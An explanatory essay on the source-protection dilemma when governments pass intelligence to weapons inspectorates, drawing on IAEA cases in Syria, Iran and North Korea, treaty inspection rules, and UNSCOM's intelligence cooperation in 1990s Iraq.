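# National intelligence as a trigger for weapons inspections, and the problem of protecting its sources

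## What is the source-protection dilemma?

International inspectorates, the bodies that check whether states keep an arms or technology agreement, often first hear of a hidden weapons programme from a government's intelligence service. In April 2008, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, received information that a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, bombed by Israel the previous September, had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. Some governments also named three other locations that they linked to it, and gave the IAEA satellite images of all four places. The IAEA wanted answers from Syria, but according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), it planned to show Syria the images only as far as the governments that supplied them had authorised.

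The source-protection dilemma arises when a government accuses another of cheating. The accuser must reveal enough for others to believe it and act, but whatever it reveals may show the accused how it found out. It wants to protect its sources and methods, which are the people, intercepts, satellites and techniques its intelligence service used to get the information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) uses its title as the name for the same problem, and argues that international organisations can ease it by keeping secret what governments tell them.

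### The IAEA and what it can see

The IAEA is the inspectorate in most of the well-known cases. Its main tool is safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A Secretariat of inspectors and analysts, led by a Director General, carries out this work, and a 35-state Board of Governors makes the decisions, including whether a state has broken its obligations. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011 and reported it to the UN Security Council (Al-Monitor, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

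The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force, a voluntary addition giving inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 states it could vouch only for declared material, and even a careful audit of that material will not reveal an undeclared building.

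After the 1991 Gulf War, it came out that Iraq had hidden a massive nuclear weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. Since then, as Hibbs (2012) describes in *Intel Inside*, the agency has put more of its effort into looking for clandestine work and has relied more on outside information. Most of this information is open-source, but the dilemma arises from the information that one government gives the IAEA about another. This member-state information arrives rather informally. According to Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked in the Secretariat and are quoted in Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a government usually hands the material to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the official in charge of safeguards, or gives a closed briefing at its embassy. Rauf and Kelley found no established process for passing any of it on to the accused state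 or to the Board.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that verification cannot do without intelligence sharing, although sharing is risky for both inspectorates and intelligence services, because the two have complementary strengths. States see an inspectorate as legitimate, so it can go on site, verify what a state has declared, and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. An intelligence service lacks this legitimacy, but it is more flexible and better at detecting the first signs of hidden activity, which an inspectorate can then follow up.

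To investigate the bombed site at Dair Alzour in Syria, the IAEA needed both governments' intelligence and its own inspections. No commercial company had sharp satellite images of the site from the weeks just after the bombing. The first that the IAEA could obtain dated from 24 October 2007, seven weeks after the raid, and showed that large-scale clearing and levelling had already taken place. The IAEA therefore had to use governments' pictures to see the ruins. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 collected evidence that satellites could not, including environmental samples in which laboratories found particles of chemically processed uranium. The inspectors also saw pumps with enough capacity to cool a reactor of the alleged size.

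The IAEA received the information seven months after the bombing. Its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the use of force and the delay in sharing the information had "severely hampered" the agency's work.

### What the three parties want and fear

The accusing state wants others to act against the suspected programme, but it also wants to keep watching the programme afterwards. If it loses a source, it also loses whatever that source would have reported in the future. The accusing state is also seldom neutral. Governments mostly spy on countries they have a quarrel with, and other states know this and discount what they hear.

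The inspectorate wants to find out what is true and to have its findings accepted by states that do not trust the accuser. It risks receiving false information from the accuser, and it risks working, or appearing to work, for an intelligence service. Rauf and Kelley warn that the IAEA cannot act as a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence agencies whether their information was good. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats began calling the agency's approach "intelligence-driven" as a criticism. They worried that bad information might give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in places where Russia had allies and interests.

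A state facing an inspection wants to know what it is accused of. In 2012 the IAEA asked to visit Parchin, an Iranian military complex where it suspected experiments for nuclear weapons. Iran refused. Dawn's *Iran not ready for visit to suspect nuclear site* (2012) says Iranian media reported that the agency had given neither reasons nor a document to justify the visit. That same year, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that the West wanted safeguards that would let it into the "national security domain" of weaker states. Russia's governor at the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, argued in 2014 that every state should have the right to defend itself publicly against false allegations, and that the Secretariat should disclose where its outside information came from.

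An accused state may also fear, with reason, that it will be bombed. In Syria, the bombing came before the inspections. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

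The dilemma is hard for an inspectorate because neither side's position on sharing the original documents shows whether that side is honest. An accused state will ask for them whether it is innocent and wants to expose a forgery or guilty and wants to find the leak. An accuser will refuse whether it is protecting an agent or made the documents up.

### What each kind of intelligence gives away

Satellite imagery is usually the least damaging intelligence to reveal, because most governments assume that satellites pass overhead. Showing a picture still tells the accused state that someone has noticed the site and how sharp the camera is. This can help the accused considerably, because it can then move or obscure what the picture shows, as Carnegie and Carson point out in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They add that exposure does little harm when the target already knows about the method or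 cannot adapt, for instance because it lacks the money to move a plant underground.

Intercepts are more delicate because speakers who see a transcript of one telephone call learn which line is unsafe and change it, so the service loses every later call. For human sources, Carnegie and Carson list the risks as expulsion, imprisonment and death. Leaving out a source's name may not help, since the content alone can identify the source if, for example, only four people were in the room.

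Stolen documents pose much the same danger, because somebody had to copy them or carry them out. The file on Iran included a 2003 letter with handwritten notes. The news site Common Dreams (2008) reported that the United States would not let Iran have a copy because Iranian security officers could identify the writer by the handwriting. That explanation comes from a single unnamed US source, but it is easy to believe. A firm that handles secret work may also number its copies or mark each with a name, which would let its security office identify whose copy was taken.

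Procurement records (orders, invoices, shipping papers) fall in between. The accused can trace an invoice back to the supplier, bank or freight agent that might have passed it on, though there may be several candidates. The records are also weaker as proof, since most equipment has more than one use. The IAEA considered Syrian purchases in its inquiry and conceded that the goods might have been meant for non-nuclear use.

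To protect a source, an accusing government can remove identifying details from its evidence before handing it over, which intelligence services call scrubbing. But those details are largely the same ones that others need to authenticate the evidence, that is, to confirm that it is what the accuser says it is and comes from where the accuser says. For example, an Iranian security officer could use the handwriting in a set of notes to find the writer, and an independent examiner could use it to check whether the supposed writer wrote them. Typing out the notes protects the writer but leaves the examiner no handwriting to compare. Hibbs notes that a government will similarly degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate.

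Once a state removes every detail that could expose its sources, its disclosure is just a conclusion from a party with a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson observe that such a disclosure may raise more questions than it answers and gives the recipient too little information to investigate further.

Inspectors can partly get round this dilemma through corroboration, which means supporting a claim with evidence that does not share its origin. The uranium particles that the IAEA itself collected at Dair Alzour are an example. Syria suggested that they had come from the Israeli missiles. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009), the agency thought this unlikely because the particles' composition and shape did not fit uranium munitions. The IAEA could say so without anyone revealing an intelligence source. The particles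 did not prove that the building was a reactor, but Syria had to explain them.

### Lead, evidence and justification

How much an accuser must disclose depends heavily on what the intelligence is for. There are three uses that people tend to run together.

Intelligence can serve as a **lead**, which inspectors use to decide where to look. This use requires the accuser to reveal the least. The inspectors need a location and enough background to judge the trip worthwhile, and the accused need learn only where they want to go. A visit can then show that the tip is false or, if it is true, give the inspectors evidence of their own.

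A request for access reveals which sites the accused state's opponents know about, even before anyone shows that state any images. The IAEA asked Syria on 2 May 2008 for access to three locations besides Dair Alzour. Satellite images show landscaping and the removal of large containers at those sites shortly afterwards, though the IAEA acknowledged that this might have been unrelated to Dair Alzour. A state can also refuse the request, as Syria did in effect by not answering, and as Iran did at Parchin.

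When intelligence is used as **evidence**, it becomes part of a finding against a state. The accused state needs to see the material to answer it, and Board members need some reason to rely on it, but the accuser would trust few of them with the raw version. This problem was central to Iran's case. In 2005, a member state disclosed to the IAEA over a thousand pages on suspected weapons work, which the agency called the alleged studies documentation. Iran admitted that some names in the documents were correct, but said the documents were forgeries and asked for originals or at least copies. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, asked the governments that had supplied the papers to let him share them, and told Iran to say which parts were accurate and to back up its denials. By Iran's account, in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome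 of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the United States withheld permission to hand over the documents, and Iran could view only electronic versions.

The Syrian record on this point is somewhat unclear. In February 2009 ElBaradei was still calling on Israel and other states to let their information be shared with Syria. But that June the IAEA (2009) reported that it had been offering since May 2008 to share all its satellite imagery, including other governments' pictures, and that Syria had declined. Perhaps the offer always depended on those governments' consent. If Syria did turn it down, the refusal suggests that Syria preferred not to see the evidence, since a state that has seen it is under more pressure to answer it.

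Intelligence used as public **justification** has to persuade governments and voters who will never attend a closed briefing, and showing it to them also reveals it to the accused. Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, noted that intelligence had long been a "dirty word" at the United Nations, but that governments were by then using it to justify military strikes, target sanctions and indict war criminals. In 1962 the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won President Kennedy support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. The following March the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and the agency's director reported that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Governments still make such disclosures. Huw Dylan, an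 intelligence scholar at King's College London, and his co-author examined the American disclosures about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, and welcomed the practice but warned that it carries risks.

An accuser does not fully control how its information is used. The governments' information about Dair Alzour served first as a lead that sent inspectors there. By the time they arrived, the building was gone, and the IAEA had no images of its own from the days after the raid, so the governments' pictures became part of its assessment. Syria's old government never cleared the matter up. The IAEA could not state as established that Syria had failed to report a reactor under construction until after the fall of Bashar al-Assad and visits in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Board closed the case by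 consensus on 9 September, according to The New Region's *IAEA ends Syria's nuclear non-compliance case* (2026), more than eighteen years after the first tip.

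## When may an inspectorate act on a government's intelligence?

The IAEA can ask a state about anything it hears, but it needs a legal power to send inspectors somewhere the state has not declared. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement provides for special inspections. States that have also accepted an Additional Protocol must allow complementary access, which means short-notice visits to further locations. Neither power comes with a rule on how good another government's intelligence must be before the agency may act on it. The IAEA's Board of Governors argued about this in 1992 and had to decide it in practice a year later, over North Korea.

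### Special inspections

Comprehensive agreements all follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which limits routine inspections to certain "strategic points" in declared facilities. Iraq exploited this limit before the 1991 Gulf War by running parts of its secret programme in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*).

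Paragraph 73 of the model lets the agency go further. It may make a special inspection if it considers that the information the state has provided, together with the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate" for the agency to meet its responsibilities. The test therefore concerns the accused state's own account. On a literal reading, a foreign government's tip cannot meet it alone, but it can help to show that the account is incomplete.

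Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency can get access to additional places "in agreement with" the state. If the state refuses, the disagreement goes to the agreement's procedures for settling disputes, which include arbitration. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", however, paragraph 18 allows it to call on the state to act without delay, before those procedures are finished. The agreements set no notice period, as a British minister told Parliament in December 1992 (Hansard, 1992).

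In practice the IAEA hardly used its power to carry out special inspections, partly because people thought it needed a very strong case. Before the Gulf War, at least one government suspected Tarmiya, a site where Iraq was building a uranium enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with this intelligence at the time, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

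### What the Board left unsaid in 1992

After Iraq, the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, wanted to lower that barrier. In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper asserting that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. It said the information prompting an inspection could come from scientific journals, export records, or what member states had collected "through national means", a euphemism for intelligence. Blix also planned a small unit under his direction to assess incoming information.

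The Board replied on 25 February 1992. It reaffirmed the right to make special inspections and to obtain additional information and access to additional locations, and said that it expected such inspections "only on rare occasions". It did not mention intelligence, because some members strongly supported its use and others opposed it. Germany and Belgium immediately complained about the omission. The German representative insisted that the Director General had both the authority and the duty to use all information "regardless of its source" once his staff had examined it critically. France thought that the agreed text already allowed this, but other governments read it more narrowly, and the Board postponed the question.

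Romania itself asked for the first special inspection, so the case did not test whether an inspectorate may act on a government's intelligence. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) records that in April 1992 the country's new authorities reported discovering laboratory research on nuclear fuel done under the former regime and invited the agency in.

### North Korea, 1992–93

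North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. American satellites had been watching the Yongbyon area since 1960, and in 1980 one of them spotted the foundations of a new reactor there, according to a history published by Brookings (2016).

In its first declaration, North Korea said that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from extracting it, which should match if both come from a single batch of fuel. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they did not match, and the plutonium did not fit the history that North Korea had given for the fuel either. Swipes taken inside the glove boxes where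 workers had handled the material pointed to several rounds of reprocessing. The undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or to kilograms, and the agency could not tell which from the samples alone.

The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded as much as a full reactor core in 1989 and reprocessed it. It gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. The structures looked like radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. If inspectors could analyse the waste, they could estimate much more accurately how much plutonium North Korea had made.

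In September 1992 North Korea allowed IAEA officials brief visits to two places that they suspected of holding waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other they saw a one-storey building under military control, and the IAEA later learned that it also had an underground level. The agency asked to go back and take samples there, and to see a second site, across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors.

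In January 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA access to two sites, objecting that they were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA's team replied that a military label did not exempt a site. On the second objection, it said that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

That reply met the terms of paragraph 73. North Korea's own plutonium had shown its declaration to be inadequate, so the agency did not have to argue that American intelligence was reliable enough to justify an inspection. The inspectors used the intelligence only to decide where to look for the explanation. The two kinds of evidence were not entirely separate, though. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, notes in the retrospective *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the United States and other countries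 also lent the IAEA expertise in evaluating the samples. Still, North Korea had itself presented the plutonium to the inspectors, so it could hardly call the material a foreign forgery.

Blix formally requested access on 9 February 1993 and took the matter to the Board on 22 February. The Secretariat showed the governors the American images. In an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the pictures first showed the waste area, then the same ground covered with earth and grass and planted with trees. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the Board was essentially "stunned to silence".

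Three days later the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It then accused IAEA officials of joining a plot by a hostile party to strangle its socialist system. Blix offered to discuss arrangements to ease North Korea's security concerns at the two sites, provided inspectors could still take samples. North Korea did not let them in. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

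### What showing the images achieved

According to the oral history, the sequence of images was enough to persuade the Board. A year after leaving intelligence out of its decision, the Board accepted the Secretariat's right to receive such material and act on it. It also demanded, for the first time, a special inspection that the state concerned did not want. Viewers can dispute what a building is for when they see a single picture of it, but a series showing someone burying the building leads them to ask why.

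But the images did not get inspectors into the sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, and in October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Meanwhile, outsiders could only guess at the size of its plutonium stock. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance that it had already made one or two weapons at "better than even", an estimate that, according to Froscher, officials in Washington bitterly disputed. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that inspections reduced uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear past more than satellite images did. That seems right, since it was the inspectors' samples that exposed the false declaration.

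Showing the pictures also weakened American intelligence-gathering, though probably only slightly. North Korea learned which two sites had exposed it and that the United States had photographed both before and after the landscaping. Any government that heard about the presentation could conclude that it must hide a building from the day construction starts. But North Korea surely knew that satellites passed over Yongbyon, and it could not move buried waste without being seen again. Even so, the IAEA avoided naming the United States as the source in the main text of its public report, which refers to "a third party".

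Lawyers still dispute whether North Korea's refusal broke its agreement. In Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, the law professor Dan Joyner argues that it did not. Paragraph 18 empowers the Board only to "call upon" a state, which he reads as an exhortation rather than an order, so he concludes that a state may decline a special inspection without a breach. In Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), he also disputes that the standard agreement lets the agency search for undeclared material by means the text does not specify.

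The Board took the opposite view in 1993. The report behind its finding cited North Korea's refusal to allow access to the two sites under Articles 18, 73 and 77 of its agreement, which correspond to the model's paragraphs. But the report also cited North Korea's refusal to allow ordinary inspections to check its initial declaration, and North Korea had to allow those on any reading of the agreement. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks for a state that refuses only a special inspection. Several former officials and analysts urged the agency to demand a special inspection in Syria in 2009 and 2010, but the Board found Syria in breach in 2011 without one.

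### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors a less dramatic way to get access. At a declared nuclear site they may visit any building. Elsewhere they may seek access when they have a question about the state's declarations or find an inconsistency in them. The Secretariat can decide this without a Board vote. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already at work.

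This lowers the standard that intelligence has to meet. A tip need only conflict with something the state has declared or raise a question the state has not answered; it need not show that the state's whole account is inadequate. The agency must state its reasons in writing and give the state a chance to clear up the matter first, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. No provision requires the agency to name the government that supplied the information.

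The accused state keeps some protection. It can insist on managed access, which lets it cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. At a location with no declared nuclear connection, inspectors may only take environmental samples, such as swipes or soil. If the state cannot let them in there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, for instance at a neighbouring location.

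The agency has complementary access only in states that choose to accept it. Rosenthal and colleagues report that by March 2009 only six non-nuclear-weapon states with more than one nuclear facility, including Iran, had not adopted a protocol. In such states the agency must still rely on special inspections, which have a higher threshold and have been refused before.

### Two treaties that make the accuser come forward

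At the IAEA, a government can pass on its suspicions privately, and the Secretariat then approaches the accused state in its own name. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a government that wants an inspection must request it openly. A council of member states can then stop the inspection under the first treaty, while under the second the inspection needs the council's approval to go ahead.

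| | Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Nuclear tests: on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What the accuser must supply | The location, the suspected breach and all appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information from national technical means, or both |
| Vote | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it | The inspection needs at least 30 votes in a 51-member council |
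| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Arrival of inspectors | At least 12 hours after the accused state receives notice | Within six days of the request |
| Use so far | No known request since the convention took effect in 1997 | None, because the treaty has not entered into force |

How much intelligence an accuser must reveal depends partly on whether members vote to approve an inspection or to block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 council members vote against it. The council may block it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser can therefore withhold a good deal of intelligence, as long as its request looks serious. The accused state must accept the inspection, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and Joyner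 notes that refusing would breach the convention.

Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser has to persuade 30 governments in four days, which requires fuller disclosure. The negotiators eased this burden by limiting the kind of evidence a request can use. The treaty allows evidence from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, only if the state gathered it consistently with international law. This rules out espionage, so an agent's report or a stolen document cannot support a request. A government can still use a spy's information to decide where to point its satellite, and then bring the satellite's picture to the council.

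Rauf and Kelley, whose assessment Jenkins quotes, want the IAEA to borrow from these procedures, mainly because the accused state can answer before a council. The chemical weapons record is a reason for some caution. That convention makes it very easy to get an inspection approved, yet no state has asked for one. A likely reason is that the accuser must put its name to the charge and faces embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, both of which it can avoid at the IAEA.

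### The dispute over the State-Level Concept

Inspectors can also act on intelligence without demanding entry to a new site, by examining one country more closely than another. This caused a dispute at the IAEA between 2012 and 2014. Under the older system, how often inspectors came depended largely on the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material. The agency had been moving towards planning its work for each state as a whole, using everything it knew about that state, an approach it called the State-Level Concept. By 2014 it had tailored plans for 53 states.

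Hibbs reports that Russia, which was already calling the approach "intelligence-driven", argued in 2012 that member states should formally approve it. That September the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked for an explanation. The agency's reply, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), made matters worse. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the agency, describes a "decidedly vitriolic response" in which some governments also attacked safeguards measures dating from the early 1990s.

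The Secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states and tried again with the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. It described information from third parties as "a very small part" of what it had, compared with about 700,000 entries a year from states' own accounting reports. Its staff checked such information before using it and had found some of it "lacking in credibility". It began any follow-up by approaching the state concerned. The Secretariat said it would keep informing the Board about how it used such information.

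These assurances were sensible, but the point about quantity did not address Russia's concern, since a handful of photographs had mattered more in North Korea than any number of accounting entries. The Secretariat also did not promise to tell an accused state where an allegation came from, or to let anyone outside the agency check whether a document was authentic.

In September 2014 the Board took note of the document, neither approving nor rejecting it. The Board had done the same with an earlier version of the approach in 2002, and the Secretariat had still gone ahead with it, as Rockwood recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The General Conference added by consensus that the agency must consult each state closely and obtain its agreement to the practical arrangements for new measures in the field.

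Russia welcomed all this and asked for more. At an IAEA symposium that October, Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, said the Secretariat should disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections, and defend its credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He said the Secretariat should consider third-party information only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly. If a state without an Additional Protocol could not explain signs of undeclared work to the Secretariat's satisfaction, he wanted the Board to decide what to do next. He also warned that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own leads and turn its safeguards department into "their branch".

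The American images of Yongbyon would have come close to passing this test, because Washington let the whole Board see them. A document that could lead the accused to the person who copied it would fail, even if it was genuine. Russia had its own reasons for wanting a strict rule, but the Carnegie Endowment (2014) thought its questions at the symposium were good ones that the IAEA needed to answer to governments' satisfaction. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Rauf and Kelley were still asking the Board to specify how the Secretariat should receive and handle intelligence.

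## What happened when UN inspectors in Iraq worked with spy services in the 1990s?

Berdennikov's fear that intelligence services would take over an inspectorate had already partly come true in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm Iraq. At first, intelligence services gave UNSCOM tips. By 1996 UNSCOM was recording Iraqi radio traffic for them to decode, and in 1998 the United States took over the recording. Newspapers revealed this in January 1999, and by the end of that year the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM.

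### Why UNSCOM had to borrow intelligence

Security Council resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM handled all of these except the nuclear programme, which the resolution assigned to the IAEA's Director General, with UNSCOM's help. Until Iraq complied, it could not freely export oil. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that he had expected a quick, technical job. He assumed Iraq would hand over the weapons because it stood to earn at least $15 billion a year from oil if it did.

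Iraq was supposed to declare what it had, and inspectors would check the declaration. But Robert Gallucci, the American who became Ekeus's deputy, already knew from intelligence that the nuclear declaration was false, as he explained in Yale-UN Oral History's *Robert Gallucci* (1998). UNSCOM could not discover the truth alone, because it started with only Ekeus, Gallucci, one other official and a secretary. When Gallucci asked Washington for help, many officials, especially at the Defense Department, answered, "We gave at the office."

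Ekeus wrote to governments asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons. About 35 replied, by the recollection of Scott Ritter in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998). Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to set up an Information Assessment Unit at UN headquarters in New York. The unit had a modest job at first. It received material from governments, kept it safe, and analysed it just enough to help planners choose sites. (Ritter gave this interview two months after resigning in protest at American policy, and he is not shy about his own importance, but colleagues' accounts support much of what he says.)

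The unit mainly handled photographs from a U-2, a high-altitude American reconnaissance plane that began flying over Iraq for UNSCOM in August 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets, and the American pilot was formally under its command. The film went to Washington, where American analysts examined it and sent UNSCOM prints and written reports. The United States paid for all of this, but it forbade inspectors to take the pictures into Iraq, so some teams set out with hand-drawn maps. Ritter admits that he and other chief inspectors often broke the rule. The conditions for American satellite images were stricter, and UNSCOM's planners had to return them after studying them.

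Inspection teams assembled in Bahrain, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a secure facility called Gateway. Intelligence officers from those countries briefed inspectors there before a mission and questioned them afterwards. David Kay, an American who led early nuclear inspections in Iraq, defended this exchange in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). He said that analysts who spend their days with photographs and intercepts get "a very strange picture of reality", and that their next tip will be no better unless inspectors tell them what was there.

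Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, since few people outside state weapons programmes know how such programmes work. Each inspector signed a contract promising to report only to UNSCOM. Ekeus believed that most kept the promise, but Ritter believed that every inspector supplied by a government briefed that government on returning home. Ekeus authorised some of these briefings so that inspectors would not have to hide them from him.

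Some of the leaks helped Iraq. Ritter accused Russia of placing inspectors on teams to collect information and then passing it to Baghdad. UNSCOM reacted by telling fewer people its plans. On Ritter's surprise inspections, most team members learned their destination from a sealed envelope they opened in the car.

### The finds of 1991

In June 1991 a tip from American intelligence led inspectors to equipment for enriching uranium. The IAEA's first team had just left Iraq without finding anything. An American analyst then noticed that Iraqis had buried large objects beside the Tuwaitha nuclear centre before the team arrived, and were digging them up as it left. The analyst had happened to study another bombed site during the war, which nobody had linked to nuclear work, and he remembered seeing the same odd shapes there.

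A second team went to Baghdad to demand access to the objects. It wanted to show the Iraqis the satellite photographs, but the United States refused. Kay heard that President George H. W. Bush had made the decision himself. As the team had feared, the Iraqis said they did not know what the inspectors meant and could not help unless the inspectors showed them.

For about a week, Iraq kept the team away from the equipment while moving it from place to place. The IAEA normally named each destination a day ahead, which gave Iraq time to move it. So one evening Kay told his escorts that he would be going "toward" a base he had already visited. The next morning he drove past it to another base, where American analysts thought the equipment now was. The commander refused to let him in but, apparently unaware of what was on his base, allowed three inspectors to watch from a water tower. Almost at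 once they saw vehicles leaving at the back. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy of more than 85 vehicles while Iraqis fired shots.

The trucks were carrying calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate out the type of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so nobody expected Iraq to choose it. American intelligence had found the right base, but it had wrongly assured Kay that the base had no back exit, and its directions put the landmarks on the wrong side of the road. The inspectors settled the matter with their own photographs, which, unlike the satellite images, they could show to anyone.

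That September Kay led another team to Baghdad, again acting on intelligence, and seized documents on Iraq's efforts to design a bomb. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with papers. But in June 1992 The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* reported that the inspectors were running out of such leads.

### What the inspectors worked out for themselves

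Other findings came from UNSCOM's attempt to account for each of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union. Its staff asked Israel and the wartime allies how many Iraq had fired at them. If Iraq said it had used a missile in a test, the staff asked for the test order.

This work also relied on less secret information from governments. Governments directed inspectors to companies that had sold equipment to Iraq, and the companies provided invoices. Kay found these extremely valuable because Iraqi officials tended to admit only as much as they thought the inspectors already knew. An invoice showing a larger quantity than the officials had admitted exposed the lie. Since Iraq had placed the orders itself, it could hardly claim to know nothing about them.

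Ekeus considered the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme UNSCOM's greatest achievement. Iraq had denied for years that it had one. Inspectors had taken samples in 1991 around Al-Hakam, a large plant outside Baghdad, and found nothing. When scientists retested the samples in 1993 and 1994 using new DNA techniques, they found traces of anthrax. Ekeus points out that UNSCOM told the Security Council about the programme before any senior defector did.

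Inspectors also found things that intelligence services had missed. Iraq had disguised Al-Atheer, a major nuclear weapons site, as a half-finished building project. Wartime planners therefore bombed its cafeteria but not its main building.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM, the Jordanians, the CIA and the British all questioned him. Ritter thought he provided limited technical detail. Iraq's reaction mattered more. Iraqi officials took Ekeus to a chicken farm and handed over 1.5 million pages of documents, evidently hoping to make Kamel's testimony worthless. In a sense they succeeded, because the documents were better evidence than anything he had said. UNSCOM could also use them without having to protect a source. Iraq could not know how much Kamel had revealed, which probably made it disclose more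 than he had.

The Americans who debriefed another defector, Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former deputy head of Iraqi military intelligence, did not believe him, but UNSCOM was able to test part of his account. He had reconstructed a five-page document from memory, and inspectors later obtained the third page of the original, which matched his version exactly. Ritter concluded that they had to take the other four pages seriously. The match showed that Samarrai had seen the document and remembered it well, but not that everything else he said was true.

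### How sharing became joint collection

From 1991, Israel gave the United States intelligence about Iraq, hoping it would reach UNSCOM. According to Ritter, the intelligence piled up in Washington because American rules forbade passing on another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it. Ekeus at first thought direct contact with Israel was too sensitive, but in 1994 Israeli experts began visiting UNSCOM in New York. Their papers described in detail how Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors.

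That October, Ekeus sent Ritter and two colleagues, a Russian and a German, to Israel to propose closer cooperation. "If this gets out, we're dead," Ekeus told Ritter. The two sides agreed that UNSCOM would bring U-2 film to Israel, with American approval, and that Israeli analysts would study it alongside Ritter. American analysts had concentrated on fixed facilities, while the Israelis had long experience of tracking moving targets. When an Israeli analyst spotted something on the film, the sighting also gave his superiors an excuse to release other intelligence about it. The work started in earnest in July 1995.

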